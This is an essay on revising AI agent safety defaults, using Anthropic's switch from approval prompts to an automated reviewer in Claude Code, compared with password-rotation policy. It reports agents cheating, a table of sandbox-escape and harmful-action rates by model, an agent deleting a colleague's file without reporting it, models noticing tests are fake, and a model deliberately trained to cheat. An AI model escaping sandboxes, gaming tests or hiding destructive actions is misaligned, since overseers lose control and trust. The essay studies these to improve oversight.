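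Anthropic has already withdrawn one safeguard because tests could not show its benefit. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic used a few exercises that gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy and hardly any that they helped. It trained one version of the model with the exercises and one without, and released the one without, which employees found much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the variation between earlier training runs.

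Anthropic now considers dropping the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a broader set of them. On a ten-point scale of how badly a model argues its way past evidence or rules, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Because the comparison used only 12 test scenarios and the broader set, it doesn't show how much the original exercises would have helped. Like an office dropping password rotation, Anthropic had weighed a daily nuisance against a benefit it could not see, but in Anthropic's case the benefit was probably real.

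### Findings that expire with the model

An administrator could safely rely on ten-year-old findings about how people choose passwords, because those habits changed slowly. People were reusing parts of their passwords in 1999, and they were still doing so in Habib and colleagues' survey two decades later.

Findings about one AI model may not apply to the next. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

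Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A safeguard against cheating would rarely be needed with the first model but would be needed in most runs with the second. The rate can't be inferred from the developer either, since Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan lists six days later, in 8.0%.

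Model rankings can change within months. In the UK institute's July tests, the three OpenAI models attempted to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and the two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). By December, an OpenAI model had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list. The two sets of tests used different tasks, which may explain part of the change.

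Anthropic's own comparison avoids that problem because it put eight of its models through the same two simulations. One was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and the other a set of tasks that a model could complete only by getting past a sandbox:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
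| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anyone who predicted Mythos 5's behaviour from tests of Opus 4.8 would have been badly wrong. One kind of test also can't replace another, since Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic warns that the rates in the hacking exercise are probably higher than in a fixed test, because the software running it actively tries to provoke bad behaviour.

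It is sometimes unclear whether results differ because the models changed or because the measurements did. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites a NIST review that found cheating in 0.3% of records from Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks and found that 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. The first figure is a share of all records, the second is a share of successes, and the models were different. NIST had also cautioned that its review might have missed cases. Still, anyone who took 0.3% as a lasting fact about AI agents would have been wrong within a year.

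The reviewers are models too, so the evidence for them goes out of date in the same way. Anthropic's March results came from a reviewer running on Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's April results from one running on GPT-5.4. A newer model may well do better, as OpenAI found in its tests, but Yang and colleagues found that this is not always true.

Tests on models are much quicker to repeat than studies of people. Gray Swan runs its tests on each new release, while Anthropic had to hire testers for its study of permission prompts. Findings about people can also go out of date, because people's responses to requests depend partly on how often the agent proposes something worth refusing. But quick repetition helps only with known situations. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so running its old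 tests more often would not have predicted what Mythos 5 did.

### The case against calling a safeguard untestable

People could also use all of these arguments to keep a useless safeguard indefinitely. A defender of the permission prompt could say that it might stop a one-in-a-million disaster, that people fail independently, that a scheming model may be waiting for the prompt to be removed, and that any study showing otherwise used an older model. Defenders of password rotation similarly argued that it protected against intruders nobody had noticed, and Herley objected that no observation could disprove such a claim.

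Keeping a useless safeguard also does harm. The developers who turned off Claude Code's permission checks were less protected than they might have been with a default that annoyed them less. If being untestable were reason enough to keep a safeguard, nobody would weigh that harm against it.

A lab can also test a safeguard without usage data. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into a set of coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The lab can then count misbehaviour without relying on a person or another model to recognise it. It could run the same tasks with and without a proposed safeguard and compare the counts.

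Kouremetis tested a safeguard that many people might have kept without testing, an instruction telling the agent not to cheat. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four of the 22 models cheated more under the instruction, so a lab could not safely assume that adding it would do no harm. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure.

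Researchers can test a safeguard against behaviour that current models don't show by training a model to show it. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat and put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. If a monitor can't catch a model that researchers deliberately made untrustworthy, its owner has little reason to expect it to catch one that became untrustworthy by accident.

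This method could still fail if a model recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, whenever Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had first written that at least part of the situation was fake. The models were right, so the runs can't show what they would do if they believed everything was real. A model that is secretly scheming might do the reverse and behave well only in tests.

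It is reasonable to keep a safeguard against that remaining danger on weaker evidence if it burdens users little. A monitor that reads records after the fact meets that condition, because it interrupts nobody and the lab pays for it. The possibility that a model is secretly scheming is a poor reason to keep a permission prompt, which interrupts the developer every time.

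## Who could revise agent defaults, on what evidence and how fast

Anthropic changed Claude Code's default on its own authority, a week after announcing the change. Whoever revises a safety default needs to know how people use it and be able to change it, and preferably shouldn't profit from the decision. No organisation involved with AI agents meets all three conditions.

### Labs see the most and gain from fewer prompts

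AI labs have by far the best data on how people use permission prompts. Anthropic could count how many users had allowed every Python command and how many sessions began with permission checks off, and an outsider could not have measured either. Anthropic can also act on what it finds by shipping a new version.

Anthropic's records of harm are much less complete than its records of commands and users' clicks. If a user's colleague discovers missing files a month later, they will probably complain to the user, not to Anthropic. When Anthropic compared flagged sessions, it had a model estimate the damage from the records.

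Anthropic also benefits commercially from fewer interruptions. It cites customer results as well as safety data as reasons for the change, including 25% more code changes among business customers who adopted auto mode. It also says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. Customers who pay by usage pay more for these longer runs.

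Some of Anthropic's incentives point the other way. It stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer's work, so it now pays for that work. It would also find it harder to blame a user for a disaster its own reviewer allowed than for one the user approved.

The commercial interest may matter most when a company chooses what to test, because a company that gains from fewer interruptions has less reason to look for better ones. Anthropic compared its reviewer with the existing prompt, but reported no comparison with a single question about limits at the start of a task or with a prompt that spells out the consequences. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a prompt of the latter kind more than halved approvals of unsafe actions.

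Employers can also set the default for their own staff. The healthcare company Garner Health turned auto mode on for all 550 employees. At Adobe, one team lets the agent build web pages in auto mode, and engineers review the finished code changes. Wasted time and lost data both hurt employers, so they have reason to weigh the two fairly. But they see too few sessions to measure rare harm. If 550 people each ran five sessions every working day and one session in a million ended in disaster, the first disaster would take about a year and a half to occur, on average.

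### Outside evaluators depend on access

Outside evaluators usually have less to gain from either answer, but they can only recommend changes, and a lab decides how much they see. Apollo Research had two weeks with auto mode. Ji and colleagues needed no permission to test it because anyone can use the product, but they had to invent their own requests, so they couldn't tell how often real users' requests are as vague as the ones they wrote.

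OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training runs of its strongest models after an outside review of its internal monitoring.

In October 2026, a dispute arose over how a lab's staff may deal with such evaluators. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

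The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

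The public accounts don't show who is right. But evaluators learn much from a lab's staff, and staff who are unsure what they may share will probably share less. A written agreement on what an evaluator may see and whom it may question would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

### What developers disclose

Most developers publish too little for an outsider to judge their safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for eight kinds of public safety information about each of 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025, and found none in 135 of the 240 cases. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the index found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents.

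For agents that automate business processes, 66% of the safety information was missing, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat-based ones. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories of the index. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but the index records whether information exists, not whether anyone can check it. Anthropic's description of the tester study would count as information in a category even though the planted commands remain unpublished.

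The index by Staufer and colleagues also shows that prompts before every action were not the norm. Three command-line agents required confirmation for sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to step in once a task had started, and four of the 30 agents had no documented way to stop them. Many agents have no prompt to replace, so revising their defaults would start with adding a safeguard.

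### What counts as an incident

Better incident records would help show whether a new default was causing harm. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes two ways of passing on this knowledge. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated public authority.

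In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published guidance that covers both. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices, the last of which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. (A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that all ten practices are voluntary.

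The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. A near miss didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of doing so. One of Anthropic's internal cases would probably qualify as a near miss. Claude tried to stop processes on roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors, but auto mode blocked the commands.

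Near misses are valuable because they are more common than actual harm. A reviewer that stops 89% of dangerous actions produces about eight near misses for every dangerous action it lets through. A lab would still have to separate near misses from false alarms, because a simple count of blocked actions includes both.

NIST, NSA and CISA don't count an action caused by prompt injection as a control incident, because they treat it as instructed by the attacker. A company that judged a permission check only by control incidents would therefore miss prompt injection, the danger that most worries Simon Willison, so it would also need its records of ordinary security incidents.

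An earlier proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would go further by requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Before releasing a powerful system, a developer would write down its claims about why the system is safe enough. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident.

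The proposal concerns national security, and a 24-hour deadline would be excessive for a deleted branch, but its definition would suit a change of default. If Anthropic claimed in writing that its reviewer blocks uploads of private code to public sites, a single successful upload would count against the claim. Herley similarly told IT managers to describe the evidence that would prove them wrong.

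### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST has recognised approval fatigue in AI agents but has not yet written rules for it. In February 2026, it launched a programme to promote agents that work securely on behalf of their users, described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. That same month, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST was still asking how agents differ from other software and which standards exist for controlling their access.

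By August, NIST staff had read the public comments. In a blog post, *Back to the Future*, they warned that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue". They compared it to the repeated login requests that NIST cited when it withdrew a login method in 2025. They acknowledged that "standards may not exist to govern this challenge" and pointed to "flight plans", which are sets of actions that a user approves beforehand.

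Unlike a blog post, a future set of NIST documents might be binding. Auditors check federal systems against SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts those controls to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (NIST, 2026) includes plans for one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. NIST published the project's concept in August 2025. Fourteen months later, the only overlay draft on the project page was an outline for predictive AI, which doesn't cover agents.

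NIST (2026) has also drafted a common vocabulary for attacks on agents and their remedies. It released the draft on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The vocabulary may make test results easier to compare, but it doesn't set a default.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union has a law on human oversight of AI, but its main requirements don't apply yet. Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the risk and how autonomous the system is. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

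The AI Act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 14 applies to high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants but not ordinary coding. It will therefore cover an agent that rejects applicants, but usually not a developer's agent that deletes branches.

The EU's high-risk AI rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The EU moved these dates in July 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason.

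The Commission had requested those standards in May 2023. The European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of them, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) called the law's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that they mainly gave the EU more time.

A European standard on human oversight is being drafted. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, came out on 7 August 2026. Anthropic announced its new default, auto mode, on the same day. When public comments on the draft closed on 7 October, auto mode had been the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans for nearly eight weeks.

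Lawmakers can move faster when they want to loosen a rule. From February 2025, the AI Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. In July 2026, the European Union reduced this to a duty to support their learning. The recital explaining the change cites stakeholders' experience and data on the burden for small companies, but no evidence about whether the training helped anyone supervise an AI system. Labs weighing approval prompts against productivity face the same problem, because the burden of a prompt is much easier to measure than its benefit.

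### Whether a rule could lock in approval prompts

Audits helped password rotation persist because auditors could check the schedule more easily than whether it improved security. The presence of an approval prompt is just as easy to check. An auditor can learn from a settings file that an agent asks before acting, but not whether anyone reads the requests.

Article 14 is unlikely to cause this problem on its own, because it generally leaves the method of oversight open. It requires people to confirm individual results only for remote identification, such as by face recognition, where at least two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Individual approval is reasonable here because a mistaken match could lead to a wrongful arrest and the reviewers have something specific to compare.

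The technical standard is a more likely source of lock-in. A company that follows a European standard the EU has formally adopted for the Act is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, while a company that uses another method has to show that it complies. According to DIN, the draft contains requirements and guidance and isn't specific to any sector. If the final version required approval before each action, most companies would add approval prompts rather than defend an alternative, regardless of the evidence on whether people pay attention to them.

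Vague advice could have a similar effect. Enterprise Security Tech reports that CISA and partner agencies recommend that humans be involved in high-risk actions, and that companies start with low-risk tasks and expand an agent's autonomy gradually. This is sensible, but each company has to decide which actions are high-risk, and a manager worried about an audit is safest counting nearly all of them.

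A standards body could avoid this by specifying a result. It could require a company to show that its check, whether a person or a model, stops a stated share of dangerous actions in a published test without too many false alarms. NIST's 2017 rule similarly let agencies replace a required safeguard with a comparable one. Requiring an automated reviewer by name would repeat the mistake of mandating a particular safeguard.

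### A procedure for revising a default

The password rules and the agent studies suggest six steps:

1. **Measure the old safeguard as people use it.** The argument for rotation assumed random new passwords, and it failed because people edited their old ones.
2. **Name the replacement for each job the safeguard did.** NIST replaced composition rules with blocklists and longer passwords, but left no direct substitute for rotation's effect on unnoticed thefts.
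3. **Let independent researchers repeat the main test before the change.** Yang and colleagues found a different explanation for missed actions because they could rerun another team's benchmark.
4. **Keep a stricter setting for severe or irreversible actions.** Average results reveal little about rare disasters.
5. **Introduce the change in stages, and state in advance what would reverse it.** Otherwise, the people who made the change will decide what counts as failure after seeing the results.
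6. **Repeat the tests with each new model.** Results from one model can be badly wrong for the next.

NIST did not follow all of these when it withdrew the password rules. It had independent studies and a list of replacements, but no count of break-ins and no stated condition for bringing password rotation back. Human habits change slowly, so NIST had less need than an AI lab to keep repeating the tests.

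### The 2026 change against the six steps

Anthropic did well on the first step. It compared its reviewer with people clicking through prompts, and it counted how many users had already bypassed the prompts. It was measuring the right thing, although the testers had little to lose.

The reviewer replaced the prompt for most shell commands, web requests and outside tools. For file edits inside the project, Anthropic removed the prompt and relied on the developer's ability to undo mistakes, which isn't enough for files that control running jobs. Nothing replaced a careful user's knowledge of which files belong to a colleague.

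Anthropic did not complete the third step before the change. It had outside companies test the reviewer, but nobody independent repeated the comparison between the reviewer and people, which is the main evidence for a new default. Outsiders had seven days between the announcement and the switch, and even with months they could not have repeated the study without the planted commands.

It partly met the fourth. Anthropic describes a class of actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside site, that the reviewer is designed never to approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But the protection works only if the reviewer recognises the action, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

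Anthropic started the rollout with volunteers, then switched individual subscribers and small teams, and left large companies until later. It did not report assigning users to a mode at random at any stage, which made the rollout less informative than it could have been. If it had kept a random tenth of new sessions in Manual for a few weeks, it could have compared similar users doing similar work. If serious harm occurred in one Manual session in 10,000 and auto mode halved that rate, Anthropic would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 470,000 sessions in each group.

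The announcement of Claude Code's new default gives no condition for restoring the old one. Claude Code returns to prompting the user after three blocks in a row, but that affects only one session and doesn't show whether the reviewer is failing across all sessions.

Anthropic could set a trigger that restores the prompts before a disaster happens. Each month, it could give the reviewer 500 new dangerous commands, without running them, and restore the prompts if the reviewer missed 75 or more. A reviewer with the 11% miss rate from the tester study would miss about 55, and would reach 75 by chance less than once in 200 months. If its miss rate doubled, it would miss about 110, so the test would almost certainly catch the change. The test would not detect dangers that nobody had thought to include, so serious incidents in real use should also set off the trigger.

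On the last step, Anthropic tests its new models and starts sessions in Manual when auto mode doesn't support the model, but the announcement sets no schedule for repeating the comparison with people or the test on real overreach. There is also reason to test between model releases. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that tools, interfaces and workflows change after release, so a check that worked at launch can fail even with the same model.

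Following every step might not have changed the decision, since users who approved every prompt without reading it were probably better off with the reviewer. The missing steps matter more for users who read the prompts, and for noticing quickly if the reviewer gets worse.

### Fifteen years or five months

| Process | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password studies to NIST's prohibition | 2010 | July 2025 | 15 years |
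| EU request for high-risk AI standards to public draft on human oversight | May 2023 | August 2026 | 3 years, 3 months |
| First draft of NIST's latest password standard to final text | December 2022 | July 2025 | 2 years, 7 months |
| Auto mode's preview to default | March 2026 | August 2026 | Under 5 months |
| Anthropic's announcement to new default | 7 August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 7 days |

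The slow process wasted a lot of people's time. At the NIST survey's estimate of 12.4 hours a year, an employee who changed passwords every 90 days from 2010 to 2025 spent about 186 hours on it, more than a month of full-time work. Some organisations could have stopped requiring these changes in 2017, but they had little reason to because the advice still allowed the old rule.

The same pace would be worse for agents. Users can turn off a default they dislike, which office workers could not do with password rotation. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already started without checks. A four-year review that began when Claude Code first appeared, in February 2025, would also finish in 2029 with outdated evidence, because hardly anyone would still be using the models it tested.

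Changing a default in five months also has risks. When a lab quickly switches all its users, a mistake soon affects all of them, including people who never chose the new setting. Anthropic can restore the prompts in a day, but not a customer's deleted database. By then, users may also have given their agents wider access and got used to leaving them unsupervised.

A fast switch also makes the decision harder to check afterwards. Once auto mode is the default, the people still in Manual have deliberately chosen it and are probably more careful than most. Comparing them with everyone else would make the prompt look better than it was for the average user. A comparison from before the switch would also be skewed, because the unusual users then were those who had opted for auto mode. The lab can make the fairest comparison during the change, while it can still assign the setting at random.

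Standards bodies and labs could therefore work at different speeds. A standards body could take two or three years to agree on what evidence a lab needs to change a default, because those requirements should not depend much on the latest model. Labs could then change their defaults within months if they produced that evidence. Until such a standard exists, a lab could adopt the requirements voluntarily, although its commercial interest would make outside checks more important.

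In Anthropic's case, publishing the planted commands on 7 August and allowing 90 days for replication would have delayed the new default until early November. Developers who wanted auto mode could still have turned it on themselves, as they had been doing since March. The delay would have affected only developers who hadn't turned it on, some of whom would have spent three more months approving prompts they didn't read.
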